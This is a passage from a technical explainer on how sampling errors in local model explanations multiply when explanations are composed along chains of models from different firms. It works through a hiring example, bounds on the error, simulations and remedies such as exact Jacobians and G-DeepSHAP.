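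The parts of a composed explanation also show how an effect reaches the score. Of the 13.2 points per year in the hiring example, 11.2 come through the rating and 2 through the predicted stay. If the supplier changes its model, the developer can ask for a new explanation of the rating and keep the rest of the calculation. But if the candidate's rating also changes, the developer has to refit its own slopes, since the slope of 1.4 points per rating point applies only at a rating of 70.

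## How sampling errors multiply along the chain

Even if multiplying exact slopes along a chain gives the right answer, firms have to multiply estimates from random samples. In the hiring example, multiplying the supplier's slope of 8 by the hiring tool's slope of 1.4 gives 11.2 points per year. If sampling error makes both slopes 10% too high, the product is 8.8 × 1.54, or about 13.6, which is 21% too high. If one slope is 10% too high and the other 10% too low, the product is only 1% too low. Sampling errors can therefore build up or partly cancel along a chain.

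### A chain that changes nothing

Hopkins and colleagues start with a chain in which every model returns its input unchanged. The exact explanation of each stage is the identity matrix I, because raising one input by one unit raises the matching output by one unit and doesn't affect the others. The whole chain also returns its input unchanged, so its exact explanation is also I, however many stages it has.

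Suppose the sampled explanation of stage i is I + Δᵢ, where the estimation error Δᵢ is a diagonal matrix. Its diagonal entries are independent draws from a single non-degenerate distribution between −1 and 1. After d stages, the composed explanation is also diagonal, and its entry for input k is

λₖ = (1 + Δ₁[k]) × (1 + Δ₂[k]) × … × (1 + Δ_d[k]).

The correct value of every entry is 1, so a correct explanation gives all inputs equal weight. To see how far the composed explanation departs from this, take the logarithm of the ratio of two entries, λₖ/λₗ. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of d independent terms, one per stage, each of the form

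log(1 + Δᵢ[k]) − log(1 + Δᵢ[l]).

If each term has variance V, their sum has variance dV. The errors are non-degenerate, so V is positive and the two entries drift apart as the chain grows, even though no stage favours either input.

The derivation also requires the error distribution to give zero probability to −1, which the interval from −1 to 1 includes. An error of −1 turns a slope of 1 into 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Suppose each error is −1 or +1 with equal probability. After ten stages, an entry is 1,024 with a probability of 1 in 1,024, and otherwise 0. Its average is still exactly 1, but nearly every explanation would show the input as having no effect.

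### How fast the ratios grow

The logarithm of the ratio between two entries has variance dV, so its standard deviation is √(dV) and a typical ratio grows like exp(√(dV)). Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the ratio of some pair of entries grows faster, approximately like exp(dV/2). Their proof bounds the average of the squared logarithm. The rate exp(dV/2) would follow if the same bound held for the average logarithm of the squared ratio, but that average is zero because both entries have the same distribution.

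The expression exp(dV/2) approximates the mean ratio. In a long chain, the log-ratio is a sum of many independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian and the ratio is roughly log-normal. A log-normal variable with median m has mean m·exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of its logarithm (Gibert et al., 2024, *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*). Here the median is 1 and the variance of the logarithm is dV.

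The two rates can differ greatly. If the errors are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.29, slightly worse than the error of about a quarter of the slope in the earlier example with 50 queries. V is then 0.19. After 50 stages, exp(dV/2) is 114, and the exact mean ratio is (ln 3)⁵⁰, or about 110. A ratio one standard deviation above the median is exp(3.08), or about 22. In half of all draws, the larger of the two entries is less than about 8 times the smaller. A few extreme draws raise the mean so much that only about 6% of ratios exceed it. By symmetry, the mean of λₗ/λₖ is also about 110, so the mean can't describe how the two entries usually compare.

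With more than two inputs, some pair will usually be much further apart. For twelve inputs and 50 stages, the largest entry is typically about a thousand times the smallest. This is well above 114, so the claim that some pair reaches exp(dV/2) is true for such a chain. But the growth still depends on the square root of the number of stages, and exp(dV/2) overtakes it after about 110 stages.

### The average and the typical explanation

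One entry of the composed explanation has a mean of exactly 1 at any chain length, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. Errors with mean zero therefore leave the composed explanation unbiased. But after 50 stages the median entry is about 0.1, and about 85% of draws are below 1. The root-mean-square entry, which gives large values more weight, is about 7.4.

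The table shows how these quantities change as the chain gets longer, for the same uniform errors. The geometric mean is close to the median except in the shortest chains.

| Stages | Geometric mean of an entry | Root-mean-square entry | Ratio of two entries, one standard deviation above the median | Mean ratio of two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
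| 10 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 2.23 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 7.40 | 22 | 110 |

The typical entry shrinks because a loss outweighs an equal gain. For example, multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 gives 0.75. A few entries avoid the losses and grow very large, which keeps the average at 1. *Random multiplicative processes* (Redner, 1990) is an introductory tutorial on this behaviour, which physicists know well. According to a Clark University course page of the same name that refers to Redner's work, rare events determine the average of such a product, while the most probable events usually dominate a simulation. In the 50-stage chain, estimating the average entry to within 10% would take about 5,400 independent composed explanations, but an applicant receives only one.

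The errors can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose one input's true slope is three times another's and both have the same percentage errors as before. With a single stage, errors of at most 50% can't reverse the order. After five stages the order is wrong in about 13% of draws, and after 50 stages in about 36%.

Sampling errors can also reverse the sign of a slope if they are large enough. As before, an estimated slope has the wrong sign in 2.3% of runs if the true slope is twice its standard error. If this is true of every model in a chain of five, each with one input and one output, the composed slope has the wrong sign in about 10% of runs, because it is wrong whenever an odd number of the five estimates have the wrong sign. An applicant who follows an explanation with the wrong sign will make the score worse.

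If each of d slopes has a small, independent relative error of s, the relative error of their product is about s√d. Five stages with 5% errors give about 11%. Errors in the same direction build up faster. In the chain of 20 sines, smoothing bias reduced each slope by about 2.5% and the product by 39%. Independent random errors of the same size would typically change the product by only about 11%.

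Huang, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this rule for matrices in *Matrix Concentration for Products*. If the relative variances of the factors add up to a small total, the product's expected deviation from its mean is at most proportional to the square root of that total. The constant in this bound is conservative. For 12 × 12 matrices with a total relative variance of 0.01, the bound allows a deviation of 66%, whereas independent Gaussian errors in every entry would give about 10%.

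The error need not build up if the stages become more accurate as their number grows. *Concentration inequalities for random matrix products* (Henriksen and Ward, 2019) studies products of n factors, each equal to the identity plus a random matrix divided by n. When the random matrices have mean zero, the paper's result implies that the product converges to the identity, with an error of roughly 1/√n.

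### The general theorem

The identity chain is a special case, and Hopkins and colleagues also prove a theorem for other strict chains. They number the stages from the end, so stage 1 produces the final score and stage d receives the applicant's data. The error at a stage is the difference between the composed explanation of the chain up to that stage and the exact one. They measure it by its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries.

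The theorem assumes that every entry of every Δᵢ is independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and that each Δᵢ is independent of everything upstream. The models must be smooth and differentiable at the inputs. The constant C₁ is an upper bound on the square of the largest factor by which any single stage's exact explanation can stretch a vector. C₂ is an upper bound on the squared Frobenius norm of the exact explanation of the chain up to any stage. The theorem also assumes that every stage has m outputs, but only to simplify the formula.

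As the radius shrinks to zero, the expected squared error at stage 1 is then at most

C₃^(d−1) × (expected squared error at stage d) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where C₃ = C₁ + mσ² and C₄ = mσ²C₂.

The printed theorem also requires the average of **z**ᵢ, the input to each stage, to be zero. This must be a misprint for capital Z, the error, because the proof uses Z and doesn't require the inputs to average zero. Hopkins and colleagues repeat the misprint in the conference version. The corrected condition, that the error averages zero, is hardly an extra assumption, since it follows from the other conditions in the limit of a small radius.

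### Where the bound comes from

The proof follows the error through one stage. To avoid transposes, let every matrix have one row per output, like a Jacobian. Let F be the exact explanation of everything upstream of stage i, and Z its error, so the supplier passes on F + Z. The firm at stage i multiplies this by its own sampled explanation, Eᵢ + Δᵢ, where Eᵢ is exact. The correct answer is EᵢF, so the new error is

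(Eᵢ + Δᵢ)(F + Z) − EᵢF = EᵢZ + Δᵢ(F + Z).

The first term is the supplier's error multiplied by the true slope of the firm's model. The second is the firm's own error multiplied by the supplier's estimated slope, which already includes the supplier's error. In the hiring example with both slopes 10% too high, the supplier's error of 0.8 becomes 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, and the tool's error of 0.14 adds 0.14 × 8.8 = 1.23. The two terms add up to 2.35, the difference between the estimated 13.55 and the true 11.2.

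Squaring this sum would normally leave a cross term. Here it averages to zero, because Δᵢ has mean zero and is independent of Z. The squared first term is at most C₁ times the squared upstream error. The expected square of the second is mσ² times the expected squared size of F + Z, which is the squared size of F plus the expected squared size of Z. Adding these gives

new squared error ≤ (C₁ + mσ²) × upstream squared error + mσ²C₂.

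The theorem follows from applying this inequality at each stage, from the top of the chain to the bottom. Huang and colleagues use the same step, splitting each multiplication into a predictable change and a random part with mean zero.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the identity example, because a diagonal Δᵢ has zeros off the diagonal instead of random errors. The same argument works with σ² in place of mσ². With uniform errors, σ² is 1/12, so the mean square of a diagonal entry after 50 stages is (13/12)⁵⁰, or 54.7. Its square root is 7.4, the value in the table.

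### When the bound levels off, and when it explodes

The bound's behaviour depends on the factor C₁ + mσ². If the factor is below 1, each stage shrinks the error it inherits, so the bound levels off at mσ²C₂/(1 − C₁ − mσ²). If it is exactly 1, the bound rises by the same amount at every stage, and if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

The table sets mσ² to 0.03, C₂ to 1 and the squared error of the first explanation to 0.03.

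| C₁ | Factor per stage | Bound after 10 stages | Bound after 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 35 | About 10²⁹ |

These numbers are upper limits, and the actual error can level off while the bound keeps rising. Suppose every stage has one input, one output and a squared slope of 0.97. The true slope of the chain then gets closer to zero with each stage, which the constant C₂ does not account for. The expected squared error after d stages is 1 − 0.97^d, which is 0.26 after 10 stages, 0.95 after 100, and approaches 1 as the chain grows.

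The bound can also be far too high when slopes vary between stages. Suppose ten stages have slopes that alternate between 1/2 and 2, starting with 1/2, and the same error variance of 0.03. The true slope of the chain is 1, and the expected squared error is 0.83. But C₁ has to cover the steepest stage, so it is 4, and the bound is about 11,000. An exponential bound alone therefore doesn't show that the error in a particular chain is large.

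Kong, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes*, prove similar bounds for another kind of chain, in which errors in intermediate outputs and gradients pass through successive parts of a model during training. Their bound on the error in the training gradient has coefficients that can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Because they don't assume that errors are independent, their proof triples the squared error at each step before accounting for the slope. Some coefficients therefore grow whenever the slope limit is above 0.58, even though a slope of 0.6 shrinks any error that passes through it.

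### Absolute and relative error

The theorem limits the absolute error, but an applicant usually cares how large the error is compared with the true slopes. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose each stage multiplies its input by a, so its exact explanation is a·I, and every entry of Δᵢ has variance σ². The expected square of the composed explanation is multiplied by a² + mσ² at each stage, and the square of the exact one by a². Since the composed explanation is right on average, its expected squared error is the difference between the two. Dividing by the square of the exact explanation gives the relative squared error,

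(1 + mσ²/a²)^d − 1.

With mσ² = 0.03 and ten stages, the results are as follows, where the squared sizes refer to the slopes for one input.

| a² | Squared size of the exact slopes | Expected squared error | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00077 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 164 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the absolute error is tiny, but it is almost as large as the slopes. The last row has by far the largest absolute error but the most useful explanation. The relative error grows exponentially in all three rows, and it grows fastest where the theorem's factor is below 1. A factor below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation correctly shows which of an applicant's qualifications matters most.

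The comparison assumes that σ² does not depend on the size of the slopes. If errors are instead a fixed percentage of the slopes, mσ²/a² is constant and all three chains have the same relative error.

Exponential growth also makes little difference while an explanation is accurate, because the squared error is then roughly proportional to the number of stages. If r = mσ²/a² is the relative squared error of one stage and dr is small, the relative squared error after d stages, (1 + r)^d − 1, is close to dr. With five stages and a 10% relative error in each, the exact formula gives a relative error of 22.6% and the linear approximation gives 22.4%. By the time the exact squared error is twice the linear approximation, the relative error is about 160% and the explanation is already useless.

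A few extreme draws can still dominate the expected squared error, as they can any average. This problem is smaller when every entry of the matrix has an error, as the theorem assumes, than in the diagonal example. For example, a chain might have 50 identity stages, each with twelve inputs and outputs and an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every matrix entry. The slopes for one input should form a vector of length 1, but the estimated vector has a root-mean-square length of 17 and a typical length of 11, so most draws are far too large. The errors spread each input's effect over all twelve outputs, which adds length in nearly every draw.

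Typical sizes are much harder to calculate in general. They depend on the Lyapunov exponent, the average long-run change per stage in the logarithm of the product's size. This exponent is negative for the diagonal example and positive for the full matrices. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can approximate it for every finite set of matrices. Squared errors can be calculated with just the recursion above, which is a good reason to state the theorem in terms of them.

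### Is the bound tight?

Hopkins and colleagues say that their bound is tight, meaning that some chain's error reaches it. Their example gives each stage the exact explanation √C₁·I and the chain up to each stage the exact explanation √(C₂/ρ)·I, where ρ is the number of inputs. These requirements conflict unless C₁ is 1, because each added stage multiplies the chain's explanation by √C₁.

When C₁ = 1, the example meets all the assumptions and is the earlier identity chain, but with errors in every entry. Its squared error is exactly C₂((1 + mσ²)^d − 1), which grows exponentially with d. The example doesn't show that any chain reaches the bound when C₁ > 1.

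### Do real errors satisfy the assumptions?

With noiseless outputs and enough queries, least squares recovers a linear stage exactly, so every Δᵢ in the identity example would be zero. Any error has to come from noisy outputs, too few queries or another estimator, and each of these gives a different kind of error from the diagonal one in the example.

The theorem fits best when the error comes from noisy outputs, because least squares then gives every entry of the matrix an error with mean zero. The variances of these errors are roughly equal if the inputs and outputs have comparable scales.

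Errors may not average to zero when there are too few queries. With nine displaced points and twelve inputs, many linear functions fit perfectly, and software often returns the one with the smallest slopes. For a stage that returns its input unchanged, this shrinks the estimated slopes to 75% of their true size on average. After five such independent stages, the average slope is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the correct value.

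Direct averaging is unbiased, but it puts errors of unequal variance in every entry. For an identity stage with twelve inputs and 50 displaced points, the relative squared error is 0.225, the same as for any linear model. Over d independent stages, it grows to 1.225^d − 1. For five stages that is 1.76, or a typical error of 133%, even though least squares would explain the same chain without error.

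The theorem also doesn't cover biased methods such as ridge regression or tabular LIME, because it assumes that errors have mean zero. The errors of these methods can point the same way at every stage and build up, like the smoothing bias of the sines.

Errors in a stage's input can cause bias too. Kong and colleagues give an example with the S-shaped sigmoid function, whose slope peaks at 0.25 when the input is zero. Suppose the true input is zero, but noise in the previous stage's output makes it +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise averages zero, but the slope at both points is 0.197, so the firm underestimates the slope by 21% every time. In a hiring chain, this could happen if a supplier's model gives slightly different ratings for the same applicant.

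Errors at different stages may not be independent. Two firms that use the same software with the same default random seed, on models with the same number of inputs, could draw identical displacements and make related errors. In the extreme case, all stages share the same error. If that error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and there are ten stages, the average composed slope is 7.9 instead of 1, so the composed slope is no longer unbiased.

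Using a single variance σ² is another simplification. In the hiring chain, the tool has one slope per rating point and another per year of predicted stay, and there is no reason for their errors to have the same variance. C₁ also depends on the units. If a supplier starts reporting its rating out of 1,000 instead of 100, its slopes become ten times larger and the next firm's become ten times smaller. This leaves the final explanation unchanged but may raise C₁ a hundredfold.

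The theorem also assumes that σ² stays fixed as the radius shrinks to zero, which doesn't hold for every method. For least squares on a smooth model without noise, the sampling error also shrinks to zero, and so would the bound. If the outputs contain noise of a fixed size, σ² grows without limit. A constant σ² fits direct averaging, where the radius doesn't affect the error for a linear model. For other methods, it is more realistic to apply the recursion at the radius the firms use and allow separately for the mismatch between stages.

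### Comparison with an end-to-end explanation

Stage d is only the first model in the chain, so its error doesn't measure the accuracy of an explanation fitted by querying the whole chain, which would have its own sampling error. Hopkins and colleagues instead suggest thinking of the error at stage d as an end-to-end explanation's error, which the chain then amplifies.

Suppose each stage of the identity chain adds independent noise of the same size to its outputs, and least squares gives a relative squared error of 0.03 for one stage. An analyst who queries the whole chain the same number of times gets the combined noise of all the stages. With ten stages, the end-to-end explanation is only slightly better than the composed one, with a relative squared error of 0.30 compared with 0.34. With 50 stages, the errors are 1.5 and 3.4.

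If the error comes from direct averaging on noise-free models, access makes a much larger difference. The whole chain is still the identity, so an end-to-end explanation from 50 displaced points has a relative squared error of 0.225 however many stages the chain has. For five stages, the composed explanation has an error of 1.76, almost eight times as large.

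## What simulated chains show, and how the error can be limited

A developer can't tell from an upper bound on the error how far off a composed explanation usually is. To study this, Hopkins and colleagues compared composed explanations with end-to-end ones in simulated chains of small neural networks. The difference between them grew as the chains got longer and as each model took in the outputs of more suppliers.

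### Trees of small networks

The simulated chains are trees. The final model has a fixed number of suppliers, each supplier has the same number of its own, and so on upstream. A tree with three levels and three suppliers per model contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 models. Every model receives the applicant's twelve numbers and its suppliers' outputs, and returns one number between 0 and 1.

Each model is a three-layer ReLU network with a sigmoid output. Models further upstream are larger and train for longer on more data. A model at level 4, for example, has 64 units in its first hidden layer and makes 30 passes through 2,000 training examples. The inputs are synthetic points from two round clusters, and their yes-or-no labels come from a random quadratic formula with added noise.

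Hopkins and colleagues fitted both kinds of explanation with LIME, using 50 or 100 samples and a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. They explained 100 inputs in each trial and ran 50 trials to average over randomness in the data and training. Both kinds of explanation need about the same amount of computation. In the tree of 13 models, 50 end-to-end queries take 650 model runs because each query runs every model, and fitting each model separately with 50 samples also takes 650.

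### Three measures of the gap

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of slopes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores magnitude, so (8, 1) and (16, 2) have a similarity of 1. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding slopes, so it depends on magnitude as well.

Recourse error measures the extra effort that a composed explanation causes. Hopkins and colleagues start from an input and move in the direction each explanation recommends until the chain's decision flips. Recourse error is the distance this takes with the composed explanation minus the distance with the end-to-end one, capped at 1,000.

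Suppose the boundary between rejection and acceptance is flat and the applicant is 2 units away from it. If the applicant moves in the direction given by an explanation whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is c, they reach the boundary after 2/c units. That is 2.5 units for a similarity of 0.8, 4 for 0.5 and 20 for 0.1. If the end-to-end explanation has a similarity of 0.8 and the composed one 0.5, the recourse error is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. If the composed explanation's similarity is zero or negative, the applicant never reaches the boundary, so the measure needs a cap.

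For each measure, Hopkins and colleagues took the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles over the 100 inputs and averaged them over the 50 trials. Cosine similarity fell as the trees got deeper and as each model had more suppliers, while the recourse error and the median and 90th percentile of the squared error rose. Following the composed explanation meant moving the input farther at all three percentiles.

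The 10th percentile of the squared error seemed to improve in larger trees. Hopkins and colleagues note only that the scale of that plot is very small. The squared error can be small just because the slopes are small. For example, slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 have opposite signs, but their squared difference is 0.0004, which is less than the 0.01 for slopes of 1 and 1.1, which are nearly equal. Sigmoid outputs make tiny slopes likely, because the sigmoid is almost flat when its output is near 0 or 1.

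The cap makes the 90th percentile of the recourse error hard to interpret. If that percentile reached 1,000 in one of the 50 trials, that trial alone would add 20 to the average.

### Where the gap comes from

The end-to-end explanation in this comparison is also estimated, from 50 or 100 samples, so the gap combines the errors of both explanations. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, their expected squared errors add. In the earlier example of direct averaging with 50 points, the end-to-end explanation's error would account for half of the gap with one stage and 11% with five. This error widens the gap at every chain length, but it can't easily explain why the gap grows as stages are added.

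The benchmark's error also limits how high the cosine similarity can be. In the same example, even a perfect composed explanation would have a similarity of only about 0.9 to the end-to-end estimate. Hopkins and colleagues built the networks themselves, so they could have avoided this problem by computing the chain's exact gradient with backpropagation.

Recourse error is less affected by this problem because it tests both explanations on the chain's actual decisions. Errors in the end-to-end estimate lengthen the path an applicant must take when following it, which makes the composed explanation look better by comparison. The composed explanation still did worse, which is good evidence that it was less useful to the simulated applicants.

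It is less clear that sampling error was the reason. The printed rule for composing explanations omits the direct effect of the applicant's data on each model. If the code follows that rule, the similarity would fall with depth even without sampling error.

Suppose each model responds to the applicant's data with slopes of length 1, in a direction unrelated to the other models', and to its supplier's output with a slope of 0.5. In a chain of two models, the printed rule keeps only the part of the gradient that passes through the supplier. Its similarity to the true gradient is 0.45 with two models, 0.22 with three and 0.05 with five.

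More samples wouldn't change this part of the gap, but doubling their number should roughly halve the part of the squared gap that comes from sampling. Hopkins and colleagues plot results for both 50 and 100 samples in an appendix but don't discuss the difference.

They acknowledge that the training conditions may be unrealistic, but argue that this doesn't matter because they are measuring how faithful the explanations are, not how good the predictions are. They suggest that even untrained networks would do. This is only partly convincing, because although an explanation can be faithful to a bad model, training affects how steep and how curved the model is, which determines the size of the errors. The simulation shows that composed explanations can get worse as a chain grows, but its numbers don't carry over to a commercial hiring chain.

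### Taking more samples at each stage

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who require explanations must either limit how deep and wide chains become or require suppliers to meet an accuracy standard that gets stricter as the chain grows. The formula for relative squared error shows how much stricter the standard must be.

Suppose a regulator accepts a relative squared error of 0.04, which is a typical error of 20%. In a chain of ten stages that preserve the length of the slopes, each stage may have a relative squared error of r, where

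(1 + r)¹⁰ − 1 = 0.04.

This gives r = 0.0039, or a typical error of 6.3% per stage. If N samples are enough to limit the error to 20% at a single stage, and the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, each stage needs about 10.2N samples. The ten stages together need about 102N model calls. Fitting one explanation to the whole chain takes N queries, each of which runs ten models, for a total of 10N model calls.

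| Stages | Typical error allowed per stage | Samples per stage | Model calls, composed | Model calls, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | N | N | N |
| 2 | 14% | 2.0N | 4.0N | 2N |
| 5 | 8.9% | 5.1N | 25N | 5N |
| 10 | 6.3% | 10.2N | 102N | 10N |
| 20 | 4.4% | 20.4N | 408N | 20N |

The number of calls for a composed explanation therefore grows with the square of the chain's length. For direct averaging on a linear stage with twelve inputs, N is 281. A ten-stage chain would need about 2,860 samples per stage and 28,600 calls in total, compared with about 2,800 calls for an end-to-end explanation.

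The calculation assumes that the errors at different stages are independent, equally large and zero on average. It also assumes that N queries give as accurate an explanation of the whole chain as of one stage. If every stage adds its own noise, the end-to-end explanation needs 10N queries and 100N calls, so it has almost no advantage.

When models differ in price per call, the cheapest way to reach a given total error is to sample each one in inverse proportion to the square root of its price. If two stages are equally difficult but one costs 100 times as much per call, the expensive stage should get a tenth as many samples as the other. This costs 40% less than sampling both equally to reach the same total error.

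### Querying the whole chain

End-to-end queries remove the multiplication and include the direct effects that the printed rule omits. The obstacle is that they can cost more despite using fewer model calls, because suppliers run their own models at cost but charge other firms more. In the ten-stage example, end-to-end queries stop being cheaper once suppliers charge more than about ten times what a call costs them.

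The total number of queries also depends on how many people ask for an explanation. If each explanation takes 500 queries and every applicant gets an explanation, the total rises about five-hundredfold. If one applicant in a hundred asks, it rises sixfold. Hopkins and colleagues assume that firms would avoid these queries, which is more plausible in the first case than in the second.

A chain can also be split into blocks. If one firm runs five consecutive models, it can explain them as a single function without showing anyone what is inside the block. Ten stages split into two such blocks need about 2.0N queries per block. Each query runs five models, so the total is about 20N model calls, a fifth of the number needed to explain every stage separately.

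Research on forecasting supports working in short blocks. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, study how uncertainty about the starting point and the network's weights spreads when a network takes its own predictions as its next inputs. A 500-step forecast from such a network is a chain of 500 identical models. One test case is the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic.

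The simplest method tested followed one average path and multiplied the uncertainty by the network's Jacobians at every step. On the Lorenz system, it overestimated the spread of the forecasts and became unstable after about 200 steps. A better method followed many separate paths, each with its own Jacobians. Every 10 to 50 steps, it drew new points from the accumulated uncertainty and restarted from them. With as few as 100 paths, it closely matched 3,000 direct simulations over 500 steps.

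The forecasts use the same uncertain weights at every step, so an error in the weights affects every step. Adams and Venturi found that ignoring this connection between steps substantially underestimated the uncertainty in a second system, which had 200 variables. Tracking the connection took 48 gigabytes of memory for 100 paths. Repeated errors along a chain of explanations also build up faster than independent ones.

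Hiring chains are much shorter than these forecasts, and Adams and Venturi chose chaotic systems, which amplify small errors. In the Lorenz system, though, a small error grows by less than 1% per step on average and becomes large because there are many steps. A short chain can also amplify errors. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a disturbance can grow at first over repeated steps of a common training algorithm, even if it eventually dies out.

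### Passing exact Jacobians

A supplier with a differentiable model doesn't need to sample, because it can compute the model's exact Jacobian by backpropagation. If every supplier does this, the chain's gradient has no estimation error.

Starting the calculation at the end of the chain takes the least computation. In the hiring example, the tool's developer sends its two slopes to the supplier, who runs one backward pass and returns the chain's slopes, 13.2 points per year of experience and 1.36 per mark. A ten-stage chain needs ten backward passes in this direction. Sending full Jacobians downstream instead takes 120 passes if every stage has twelve outputs, and it reveals more about each supplier's model.

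Suppliers that can't compute derivatives can estimate them with central differences. With twelve inputs this takes 24 queries, fewer than the 50 LIME samples in the simulation, and the estimates are almost exact for a smooth model with precise outputs. Changing the estimator can therefore reduce the error far more than adding samples.

A Jacobian, even an exact one, is the wrong target for some models. A decision forest has a Jacobian of zero almost everywhere, so one forest in a strict chain makes the composed slopes zero. Firms may also refuse to provide exact slopes because competitors could use them to copy the model.

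### Passing shares instead of slopes

Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP), the method of Chen and colleagues, passes shares of a difference in output back along the chain. It can handle forests as well as neural networks.

The shares approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could change the features from the reference's values to the candidate's. For example, the candidate with 5 years of experience and a test mark of 60 has a rating of 70, and a reference with 3 years and a mark of 40 has a rating of 38. Changing experience first adds 12 points and changing it second adds 16, so its Shapley value is 14. The test mark accounts for the other 18 of the 32 points between the two ratings.

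Suppose a hiring tool squares the rating and divides by 100. Its score rises by 34.56, from 14.44 to 49, or 1.08 for each rating point. The tool's developer reports the 1.08 to the supplier, who multiplies both shares by it and gets 15.12 for experience and 19.44 for the mark. The true Shapley values for the whole chain are 15.20 and 19.36. The supplier's figures add up to the correct total, but they give experience 0.08 too little and the mark 0.08 too much.

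Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it in return for speed. The bias can be much larger in special cases. If a candidate's experience adds 10 rating points compared with the reference and a lower test mark removes 10, so that both are rated 50, the published rule passes back zero for both features, while their true Shapley values in the squared score are 10 and −10. Exact ties like this are rare if ratings are precise, but common if a supplier reports them in whole points.

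In their main test, Chen and colleagues divided a dataset on home-equity credit among three imaginary institutions. One model produced a fraud score, another produced a credit score, and a bank's model combined both scores with the bank's own data. They explained predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 reference applicants. The bank's own explanation showed only that the fraud and credit scores mattered greatly. G-DeepSHAP traced those scores back to details such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last late payment.

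The explanations were tested by hiding the five most important of the 22 features and measuring the change in the prediction. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by querying the whole chain, and was several orders of magnitude faster. G-DeepSHAP also did much better than LIME and was ten times faster.

The pattern was similar in a chain where one network extracts features from images of handwritten digits and a set of decision trees uses them to recognise zeros. G-DeepSHAP did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, about as well as IME, and was roughly ten times faster than all three. Another test involved explaining a mortality model's errors instead of its predictions, which adds the error formula as a final stage. In that test, G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than the methods based on queries.

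These tests used real data, so they were more realistic than the simulation by Hopkins and colleagues. But the chains were short, and no separate companies had to cooperate. The tests also depend on how one hides a feature, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with exact Shapley values would be.

The choice of reference applicants affects the explanation. When Chen and colleagues explained a 74-year-old man's predicted mortality by comparing him with the general population, age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and physical activity became much more important. They recommend the method mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific questions. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer exact methods or models that people can read directly, though they concede that neither is feasible when the models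 belong to different companies.

G-DeepSHAP also avoids multiplying sampling errors. It carries each reference applicant through the whole chain and averages only at the end, whereas a composed explanation averages at every stage and then multiplies the averages.

Slopes can be combined in the same order. If all the suppliers compute exact Jacobians for the same randomly displaced applicants, they can multiply the Jacobians for each applicant and then average the products. With Gaussian displacements and models without jumps, this estimates the best linear fit for the whole chain, accounting for the chain's curvature, without any supplier sharing its model.

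### The costs side by side

The table compares the remedies for a chain of ten length-preserving stages, each with twelve inputs and twelve outputs. The target for the two direct-averaging rows is a typical error of 20%.

| Remedy | Computation | Access needed | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging at each stage | About 28,600 model calls | Every supplier's help | Sampling error, mismatch between stages |
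| Direct averaging, end-to-end | About 2,800 model calls | Queries to the whole chain | Sampling error |
| Central differences, at each stage or end-to-end | 240 model calls | Either of the above | Small for smooth models with precise outputs |
| Exact Jacobians | 10 model calls and 10 backward passes | Every supplier's help, differentiable models | None in the gradient |
| G-DeepSHAP with 100 references | About 1,000 model calls, plus the shares | Every supplier's help, shared references | Bias in how it divides the total |

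A developer whose suppliers provide only sampled slopes can check the composed result with a few queries to the whole chain. Suppose sampling errors have raised the slope for experience from 13.2 to 16 points per year. An extra tenth of a year should then add 1.6 points, but the hiring chain's score rises by only 1.33. The developer can detect the error with two queries, but can't tell from them which supplier caused it.
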